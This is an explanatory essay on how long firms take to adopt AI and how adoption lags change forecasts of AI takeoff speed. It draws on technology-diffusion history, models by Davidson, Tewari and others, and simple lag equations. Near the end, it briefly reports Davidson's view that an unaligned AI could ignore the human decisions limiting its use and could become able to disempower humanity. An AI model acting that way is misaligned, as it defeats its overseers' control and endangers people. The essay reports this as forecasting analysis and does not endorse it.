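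A reader's reply on the newsletter Interconnects sets out the argument that automated coding would lead quickly to automated research, which sceptics of a fast takeoff doubt. The reader puts the probability that AI will be able to fully automate research engineering within a few years above 20%. From there, people working without AI would need perhaps five years to build AI that can do all AI research. If AI coders made research five times as fast, those five years would shrink to one. The weak step is the fivefold speed-up, since research also needs chips for experiments and people to choose which experiments to run. The speed-up also requires a company to hand nearly all of its coding to AI as soon as it is available, which no AI company had done by the autumn of 2026.

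## How long adoption takes: earlier technologies and AI so far

Takeoff models usually assume that firms switch a task to AI as soon as AI can do it, or as soon as switching saves money. Earlier technologies often took decades to spread. Most studies of this count from the year of invention, when a technology often worked too badly or cost too much to be worth buying. The adoption lag starts only once switching would save money, so it is shorter than the figures in these studies.

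### First use and intensive use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated that countries began using new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. They studied 15 technologies, including electricity, steel and computers, in 166 countries over two centuries.

Few countries recorded when a technology first arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the growth that followed. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so the shape of the curve shows how long ago a country adopted it. The level of use is separate from the adoption date. A country with a single power station has adopted electricity, but it uses it far less intensively than a country where every factory is connected.

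Later studies with more technologies give similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives 42 years for 25 technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), a working paper from the UN's intellectual property agency, gives 41 years for 31. These averages include many poor countries, and rich countries typically adopted a technology 20 to 80 years before the global average. The averages also don't show that adoption times have fallen steeply.

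| Technology | Year counted as invention | Average years until first use in a country |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The choice of starting year explains part of the pattern. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but 4G from the first commercial network. For AI, starting from the research of the 1950s instead of the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would lengthen the lag by more than 60 years.

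If their trend continued to 2022, a technology invented that year would take about eight years to reach a typical country. Generative AI arrived much faster, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try a chatbot.

Intensive use has been slower to even out across countries. On average, developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap is wider for the newer ones. The gap closes for mobile networks, but those data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Fast first use of AI is therefore weak evidence that intensive use will follow quickly. Intensive use also may not follow the S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the curve no longer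 fits once they count how much adopters use a technology.

### Electric motors

The economic historian Paul David compared electricity with computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations were operating in New York and London by 1881, but according to History News Network's account of his argument, electricity showed little sign of making business more efficient in 1900. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through drive belts, so owners built factories with several floors around the engine. Replacing the engine with one large motor left the building and the belts as they were. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

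Electric motors accounted for less than 5% of US factory horsepower in 1899, 39% in 1914, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929, according to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that productivity growth in US manufacturing sped up markedly after World War I, which they attribute to a new kind of factory designed around electric power. Factories had therefore installed many motors before most of the productivity gains arrived.

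Some of this delay was due to energy costs rather than an adoption lag. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines*, notes that early electric drives could hardly compete with steam on energy costs in many markets. A factory owner who kept a steam engine in 1890 may have made the cheaper choice.

### Telephone switchboards

Telephone operators used to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this, but AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, didn't convert its last exchange until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives and employment data to study why this took 89 years.

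AT&T had little reason to switch to automatic equipment for about the first 28 years. Its tests in the early 1900s showed that the equipment neither saved much money nor improved service. In 1917 the company began advising its subsidiaries to install the machines in large cities, where its engineers expected them to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the system by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

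Besides connecting calls, the operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. To replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, billing and accounting, and teach customers to dial. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do with a dial that had only numbers. So AT&T put letters next to the numbers, and callers could dial the start of the name.

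The machines were also worth much less in small towns. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so manual switching became difficult mainly in big cities. Many small exchanges probably kept their operators because replacing them would not yet have saved money. For those exchanges, much of the wait came before automation was cheaper, and only the rest is adoption lag. Feigenbaum and Gross don't date when each exchange would have gained from automating, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 89 years was adoption lag.

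AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well, so a lack of money or expertise explains little of the delay. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a company with rivals might have moved faster, though Feigenbaum and Gross point out that regulation rewarded AT&T for investing in equipment.

Technologies that don't require other changes have spread much faster. Farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing much else, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without reorganizing their practices. Rinehart (2024) argues in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* that the speed of AI adoption will likewise depend on how many other parts of a firm have to change with it.

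### What delays a profitable switch

Firms adopting AI face obstacles similar to the directories and billing tickets. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) lists the obstacles that stall corporate AI projects. Data may be scattered across departments. The AI must not show employees files they aren't allowed to open. Security staff have to approve it, someone has to be responsible for its mistakes, and workers need training and new routines. Costa works for an IT services company and drew the list partly from his own projects, so it is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how much each one matters.

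Some of these obstacles, such as checking, are costs that affect whether switching pays. Others take time no matter how much a firm spends. If a regulator needs two years to approve AI that would already save a bank money, those two years are an adoption lag.

Purchasing schedules can also delay adoption. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compares firms whose contracts with GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, had come up for review with firms still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The date of a review has little to do with how useful Copilot would be, so some firms were probably late only because nobody had yet raised the question. But reviews may also have brought discounts or sales pitches, which would explain part of the difference.

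### When waiting pays

A firm may also wait because it expects better AI soon. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Let *m* be the quality of today's best AI and *k* the firm's ability to use it, which includes the firm's data, skills and procedures. Installing AI costs *I*, which the firm can't recover, and saves it *k* × *m* per period. In the next period the best AI will have quality *M*, which nobody knows yet.

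- If the firm deploys now, it starts saving immediately and its ability rises by *d* through experience. But the system is built around today's AI, so it captures only a fraction ρ of the improvement from *m* to *M*.
- If the firm waits, it spends nothing now. It installs AI in the next period only if *k* × *M* is more than *I*.
- If the firm runs a pilot, it pays a small cost and saves nothing yet, but its ability rises. It can still decide against installing AI later.

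If Tewari's illustrative numbers are read as millions of dollars, installation costs $2 million, today's AI would save $0.8 million per period, and a pilot costs $0.12 million. The table shows what each choice is worth to the firm, with the quality of today's AI set to 1.

| Expected quality of the next AI | Share of the improvement captured (ρ) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
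| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the third row, deploying now would make a small profit, but waiting is worth ten times as much and running a pilot is worth even more. A firm that acts in its own interest will run the pilot and, because it expects better AI, leave the work with people for another period.

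Faster progress raises the value of waiting by more than the value of deploying if

*q* > ρ × (*k* + *d*)/*k*,

where *q* is the chance that the firm will find AI worth installing in the next period. In Tewari's example *k* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2, so *q* has to be above 1.25ρ. If the installed system captures 20% of future improvements, a 25% chance is enough. If it captures 80% or more, faster progress never favors waiting. Greater uncertainty about the next AI also makes waiting and pilots more valuable, because the firm can decline to install AI that disappoints.

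The model has only two periods, so it explains why a firm might wait but not for how long. In practice, better AI keeps arriving, and a firm that always waited for the next system would never switch. The main version also leaves out competitors, who could take the firm's customers while it waits. Many firms now use AI through an API and can replace an old model with a new one after some testing, so their ρ is probably high, which weakens the case for waiting. The model best fits firms that have to rebuild their software and procedures around a particular system.

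Evidence that firms behave this way is limited. Tewari, who works at an AI-focused investment firm, cites research by Gandhi and colleagues (2026), which found that firms with more exposure to generative AI cut their investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. The researchers attribute the cut to the value of waiting, but it was a cut in investment generally, so it doesn't show that firms held back from AI itself.

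### AI's pace so far

Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of people within three years of its first mass-market product, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The 53% comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 and counts any use, including personal use. Microsoft's measure for the United States was only 28.3% in the second half of 2025. The comparison with earlier technologies also favors AI, because early computer users had to buy a machine, while most people could use a chatbot on a device they already owned.

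Use of AI agents is at a much earlier stage. Agents were most common in IT and knowledge management in 2025, but even in those business functions, about two thirds or more of organizations reported not using them at all.

Programmers adopted AI unusually quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied a detector for AI-written code to millions of contributions and estimated the US adoption rate at around 30%, with large differences between countries and between individuals. Coding agents then spread even faster. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of GitHub projects, found that their adoption was fast and broad and included important organizations. The study probably missed many contributions that agents had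 helped to write.

Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches doctors' diagnoses in research settings often needs another three to five years before widespread use, because regulators have to approve it, hospitals have to connect it to their systems and doctors need training. Experts also expect limited deployment of self-driving vehicles in 2030. Coding assistants have so far spread more like hybrid corn, and medical AI more like the automatic switchboard. A programmer can add an assistant to her editor, run the code to see if it works and undo a mistake. A hospital can't install AI, test it or reverse its mistakes as easily, and those mistakes can injure people.

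### Will AI shorten the lag?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI models from building useful products and from the changes people and organizations make to use them. Better models advance the first, but adoption depends on how quickly people, companies and laws change, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

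Others expect a much shorter lag once AI can do a remote worker's whole job. Firms already know how to take on remote employees by creating accounts, sharing documents, assigning a manager and sending messages. An AI that could work through the same channels would need little new software or reorganization. It could also do much of the integration work itself, such as connecting databases and writing down procedures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected firms to still be integrating weaker AI when such "drop-in" workers arrived, so AI's economic effect might jump suddenly.

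The history of the switchboard partly supports both sides. AT&T's machine did only one of the operators' many tasks, and much of the delay came from finding new ways to do the others. A machine that could also have written the billing tickets and helped confused callers would have required fewer changes. But AT&T also had to persuade skeptical managers, satisfy regulators and face congressional hearings about lost jobs. An AI worker that can do the whole job still needs permission to see the data, and someone still has to accept liability for its mistakes.

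The 2026 evidence for a short lag comes mostly from software. Coding agents became common on GitHub soon after they became capable. Anthropic gave AI the lead on about a quarter of its research and development within six months, though few companies are as well placed to do this. AI use across US businesses has also risen quickly, but the Census count includes even light use.

The evidence for a long lag is that most of that use is shallow and that some firms adopted Copilot late even though it needs almost no reorganization. If firms delayed a simple tool for programmers until they had reviewed the contract, they will probably take longer to adopt an agent with access to payroll or patients' records.

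This evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides expected firms to be slow to adopt AI that does only part of a job. They disagree about what happens once AI can do the whole job, and few firms have yet handed over whole jobs. If AI does the integration, it will shorten technical delays, but it can do much less to speed up acceptance by regulators, courts and customers. The lag could therefore fall to months in unregulated office work but remain years in medicine.

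## How lags change the estimates

An adoption lag can lengthen a takeoff, shorten it or leave its length unchanged. The effect depends on whether the lag is the same at the start and end of the takeoff, and on whether it also slows AI development.

### Fixed and changing lags

Suppose 20% of cognitive tasks are economically automatable in year 0 and 100% in year 3, which is close to Davidson's median takeoff of 2.9 years. If firms switch each task to AI exactly five years after it becomes worth switching, the deployed share reaches 20% in year 5 and 100% in year 8. The takeoff starts five years later and still lasts three years. In year 3, AI could do every cognitive task more cheaply than people, but firms have switched fewer than 20% of them.

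The length changes only if the lag does. Let *T* be the number of years between the two economic milestones, *L*₁ the lag at the first and *L*₂ the lag at the second. The deployed milestones are then

*T* + *L*₂ − *L*₁

years apart.

| Lag at 20% (years) | Lag at 100% (years) | 20% deployed | 100% deployed | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Year 0 | Year 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 |
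| 3 | 1 | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Year 5 | Year 4 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | Year 1 | Year 6 | 5 |

The fourth row puts 100% deployment before 20%, which is impossible. The milestones come out in this order whenever the lag falls by more than the length of the takeoff. The negative number means that firms could finish installing the newest AI while they were still connecting the AI of three years earlier. They would probably abandon the old project and give its tasks to the newer system too. The deployed share would then jump from below 20% to 100% in about year 4, much as Aschenbrenner expects with drop-in workers.

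The lag could also grow, as in the last row, if firms start with the easy tasks and leave the regulated or contested ones until last. In a forum post about his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to 100%. He guesses that firms will take about ten years to go from deploying AI in 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. By the formula above, these guesses imply that the lag is about seven years longer for the last tasks than for the first.

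### Gradual adoption

Firms don't all switch a task on the same date. A simple way to describe a gradual switch is to assume that, each year, firms switch a fraction *r* of the tasks that would pay but that people still do. If *e* is the economic share and *x* the deployed share,

d*x*/d*t* = *r* × (*e* − *x*).

Firms switch tasks continuously at rate *r*, so with *r* = 1 they close about 63% of the gap in a year. (This *r* is unrelated to the one in Forethought's model.) On average, firms take 1/*r* years to switch a task. With *r* = 0.2 the average is five years, but firms still haven't switched about 5% of tasks after fifteen.

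Take the same three-year rise in the economic share from 20% to 100%, with 5% of tasks deployed at the start. The economic share grows by *b* = 0.8/3 = 0.267 a year, and the gap between the two shares starts at 0.15. While the economic share is rising, the gap after *t* years is

*b*/*r* + (0.15 − *b*/*r*) × e^(−*rt*),

where the e in the last term is the mathematical constant 2.718. With *r* = 0.2, the gap in year 3 is 1.333 − 1.183 × 0.549 = 0.684, so about 32% of tasks are deployed when every task would pay. From then on the gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.2) each year. It falls to 10%, which means 90% deployed, after another ln(6.84)/0.2 = 9.6 years.

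If better AI makes switching easier and raises *r* from 0.2 to 1 in year 3, firms reach 90% after another 1.9 years. The table compares this case with constant values of *r*.

| *r* | Deployed when every task pays | Years from then to 90% deployed | Years from 20% to 90% deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 74% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
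| 0.2, then 1 from year 3 | 32% | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The economic share takes 2.6 years to go from 20% to 90%. Deployment in the last row is almost as quick. It is slightly quicker than if *r* had been 1 throughout, because the slow early years delay the 20% milestone more than the 90% one. With *r* constant at about 0.29, the equation gives ten years between 20% and 95% deployed, which matches Davidson's figure.

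In this economy, the deployed share greatly understates the share of tasks that are economically automatable. With *r* = 0.2, 73% of tasks are economically automatable in year 2, but firms have deployed AI on only 19%.

A single *r* for the whole economy also ignores differences between sectors, and the slowest sectors determine when adoption is nearly complete. Suppose *r* is 1 in half of the economy, such as unregulated office work, and 0.1 in the other half, such as medicine. Firms have deployed AI for about 47% of tasks by the time it pays to do so for every task, but reaching 90% takes nearly 14 more years. With the average *r* of 0.55 everywhere, it would take 2.6 more years.

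Several recent papers use versions of this equation. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, has an unusual premise, that only human labor creates economic value, but his adoption equation doesn't depend on it. Firms move toward the technical share at a speed that depends on the cost of AI compared with the wage. The speed is multiplied by

1/(1 + e^(−κ(*w* − *m*)/*w*)),

where *w* is the wage, *m* the cost of replacing a unit of labor with AI, and κ sets how sharply firms react to the difference. If κ is 5, for example, adoption runs at under 1% of full speed when AI costs twice the wage, at 50% when the costs are equal and at 92% when AI costs half the wage. Song defines the adoption lag as the time between the date when AI can do a given share of tasks, such as 99%, and the date when firms have switched that share. That includes any wait for AI to become cheaper than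 people, so it is longer than the adoption lag counted from the date when switching pays.

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) applies the same form to countries. A country that imports its AI catches up with the frontier at a rate that depends partly on its openness to trade and its workers' skills. Catching up changes the quality of AI available in the country, not the share of tasks that firms have switched to AI.

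Chen multiplies the technical share by an adoption fraction, which gives a different result from the gap equation when AI improves suddenly. Suppose firms have automated half of the 40% of tasks that AI can do, and a new model raises the technical share to 60%. In Chen's formula, the deployed share immediately jumps from 20% to 30%, as if firms had already spent years adopting AI for the new tasks. In the gap equation, it stays at 20% at first and then rises faster than before. The gap equation is more realistic for new tasks that need their own software and training, while Chen's formula is more realistic when firms can use the better model in their existing systems.

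Late deployment would postpone most of the economic growth that takeoff models predict. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in GATE's default simulation may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and exceeds 30% a year once AI has automated 50% to 70%. With *r* = 0.2 in the example above, the deployed share reaches 30% about 2.5 years after the economic share does, 50% about 3.4 years after, and 70% about 5.2 years after. These delays can't just be added to GATE's dates. By the time firms had switched 30% of tasks, AI would be better and chips more plentiful than when the original simulation reached 30%, so growth could be higher.

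### When late deployment slows AI itself

The calculations so far kept the economic milestones fixed. But if customers adopt AI late, developers earn less and have less to spend on chips and research. If AI companies and chip makers are slow to use AI in their own work, research goes more slowly. In both cases the ability milestones move later too.

Davidson's results give rough limits for this effect. In his full model, takeoff lasts 5 years when AI goes to work immediately and 12 years without AI's help. He describes the 12-year case as roughly how fast takeoff would be if people only ever used AI for demonstrations, which amounts to a lag that never ends. An ordinary lag should therefore give a result between the two. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy also attributes about six years of the difference between his dates and Cotra's to help from earlier AI, so losing all of that help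 would delay full automation by roughly six years.

Customers' delays alone probably have a much smaller effect. In Davidson's model, if world output grows 7% a year instead of 3%, spending on the largest training runs grows four percentage points faster. Late deployment would remove some of that extra spending. However, much of the early increase in training comes from using a larger fraction of the world's chips, which developers can do before output rises. Davidson notes that the money could come from AI companies' revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, but he doesn't model either in detail. If investors pay for chips because they expect future sales, customers' delays matter less for as long as those investors are willing to wait.

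Delays in research have a more direct effect. A small change to Davidson's simple calculation shows how large it could be. In that calculation, research goes 1/*x* times as fast when people still do a share *x* of the work. Suppose that AI companies instead take *L* years to put each new ability to use, so today's speed depends on what AI could do *L* years ago:

d*x*/d*t* = −1/[15 × *x*(*t* − *L*)].

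The 15 in the equation makes takeoff last 12 years without AI's help, as in the full model. With no lag, going from *x* = 0.8 to *x* = 0 takes 4.8 years, close to the full model's 5. Solving the equation step by step from an economy with no automation gives about 6.3 years with a one-year lag and 7.3 with a two-year lag. The one-year lag adds a year and a half because each delay slows the research that leads to the next ability. These are delays in AI's abilities, and the deployed milestones come later.

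Davidson doesn't expect long lags in AI research or chip production. Neither deals directly with the public, so he expects less regulation and less resistance from customers who distrust AI. Anthropic's quick handover of work to AI supports his view of research, but it is less certain that lags in chip production will be short. The Full Takeoff Model already includes a delay between designing better chips and producing them, because factories need to be upgraded or built. Davidson also thinks AI might become able to do all cognitive tasks before earlier AI systems have improved hardware much.

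We found no published rerun of the Full Takeoff Model or *GATE* that adds an adoption lag and varies its length. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026) varies the speed of adoption, but to study its effect on workers. In its model, displaced workers retrain in programs with limited capacity, and faster adoption concentrates the displacement in a shorter period.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models an intelligence explosion with delays of different lengths between improvements in AI and their effect on AI research. It starts with no delay, so better AI immediately enlarges the research workforce. If AI's quality initially doubles about every 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinite quality after 16.65 months, a sign that it has stopped describing anything real. The paper then makes the research workforce depend on the AI of some months earlier, because new AI has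 to be trained and installed before it can do research.

With any fixed delay, however short, AI's quality stays finite at every date, because the research in any period as long as the delay is all done by AI that existed when the period began. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of AI's quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI ten times as good as today's would be followed 6.4 months later by one 100 times as good, and 6.4 months after that by one 10,000 times as good. With a one-month delay, each step would take about 2.1 months.

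By the paper's formula, using only half of the AI workforce for research would delay the explosion but not prevent it. The explosion would take nearly 44 months to arrive, about 2.6 times as long as with the whole workforce.

The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The result depends on every benefit of better AI passing through the delay, so the proof would not apply if researchers could use some improvements at once. The model also leaves out computing power and data as separate limits, which might slow progress before a delay of a month or two mattered much.

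### Davidson's adjustments for lags

Davidson's model assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it, so he used his judgment to adjust its results. He expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than the model predicts because of slow deployment in AI research, the time people need to move to new work, and tasks the model leaves out, such as gathering training data. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI's abilities might jump suddenly. The table shows how many years it takes to go from 20% to 100% of tasks being readily automatable, before and after these adjustments.

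| Percentile | Whole economy, model | Whole economy, Davidson | AI software and chip research, model | AI software and chip research, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

A 30% increase would take the median for the whole economy from 2.9 years to 3.8. The median barely changes because the extra probability of a very short takeoff lowers it again. Davidson thinks lags matter, and the adjustment for them is easier to see in the slower scenarios, where 7.6 years becomes 10 and 12.5 becomes 20.

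In the toy calculation above, a one-year lag in research makes takeoff about 30% longer, which matches Davidson's adjustment. His 30% includes other frictions, though, so the match doesn't mean he assumes a one-year lag. He says he adjusted the results by eye. His adjustment covers only ordinary testing and gradual release, and leaves out deliberate delays of more than six months meant to avoid catastrophic risks.

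Davidson's definition of a readily automatable task already includes part of the lag. He distinguishes the *necessary* lag, the time the switch would take if firms made it a priority, from the *actual* lag, the time it takes in practice. The definition's one-year limit applies to the necessary lag. This limit brings the 20% and 100% milestones closer together, because firms usually have to reorganize more to use weak AI than strong AI.

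The actual lag can be much longer than the necessary lag. An editor plug-in such as GitHub Copilot has a necessary lag of perhaps a few weeks, yet some firms adopted it only after their contract came up for review. Davidson suggests that better AI may reduce the actual lag toward the necessary one. If so, the lag shrinks during takeoff, and milestones for deployment come closer together than milestones for ability.

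Davidson's model leaves out the time workers need to change jobs and moves them to the remaining tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones. That is a reasonable approximation if AI does part of a job and the worker spends more time on the rest. If AI replaces whole occupations, people need retraining, and they start helping with AI research later or not at all. Partial automation has been more common so far, so this omission probably matters less at the start of takeoff than near the end.

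### Takeoff in ability and takeoff in impact

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. *Capabilities takeoff* is how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass those of people. *Impact takeoff* is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. He considers impact takeoff probably more important but harder to forecast. His 20% and 100% milestones include an economic test, but they measure capabilities takeoff because AI can reach them without any firm switching to it.

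Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capability takeoff. It is slower if regulations and safety concerns hold AI back and societies remove these barriers gradually over decades. It is faster if the delays get shorter as AI improves, as in the example where the lag falls from three years to one.

Many disagreements about takeoff come from measuring its start one way and its end another. If the lag falls from three years to one over that three-year takeoff, there are four possible lengths, depending on how the start and end are measured.

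| Start | End | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| 20% economically automatable | 100% economically automatable | 3 |
| 20% deployed | 100% deployed | 1 |
| 20% deployed | 100% economically automatable | 0 |
| 20% economically automatable | 100% deployed | 4 |

The third row is especially important for safety. Davidson thinks his model greatly overestimates the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone if it wanted to. Deployment lags delay the first milestone but not the second, so he thinks the second could even come first. A government that waited for AI to have a large effect on the economy before preparing for dangerous AI might therefore have no time left.

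In his forum post, Davidson estimates about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy by the time it could disempower humanity. He equates $3 trillion with automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, but expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of them by then. In that scenario, AI would be doing less than a tenth of the cognitive tasks it could do. He calls the 15% less reliable than his other estimates.

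Davidson expects impact takeoff to be slower than capabilities takeoff if AI is aligned. Workers and organizations that AI would replace may try to block it, and people may be reluctant to let AI make important decisions even when the evidence shows it is safe. But he gives two reasons it might be faster. A leading company may use its best AI for research instead of selling it, then release a far better system once progress slows. Superhuman AI might also overcome these barriers itself, for example by honestly persuading regulators that it can cure diseases. If AI isn't aligned, he expects impact to be faster, because the AI could ignore the human decisions that had limited its use.

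The equation for gradual adoption assumes that firms can buy AI as soon as it exists, but developers may delay selling it. If a developer keeps a model for its own researchers for a year, every customer's lag is at least a year, however well prepared the customer is. If the developer then releases the model to everyone, the lag ends for many tasks at the same time and deployment rises suddenly. Steady adoption in earlier years would therefore be a poor guide to adoption after the release.

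Such secrecy would also hide how far AI had advanced. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that if abilities improve quickly but spread slowly, outsiders may see little of the progress until companies decide to deploy it. Modest improvements could also spread fast enough to transform the economy without any sudden advance in AI.

Definitions of takeoff based on economic growth include the lag because they measure impact. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A shrinking lag makes slow takeoff in this sense less likely, even if AI's abilities improve steadily, because the economic effects of several years of progress arrive together. Davidson's preferred growth-based definition measures how long annual growth takes to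 rise from 5% to 20%. Both definitions can be checked against official statistics, unlike the readily automatable share, but his model's growth figures for them do not allow for delays in deployment.
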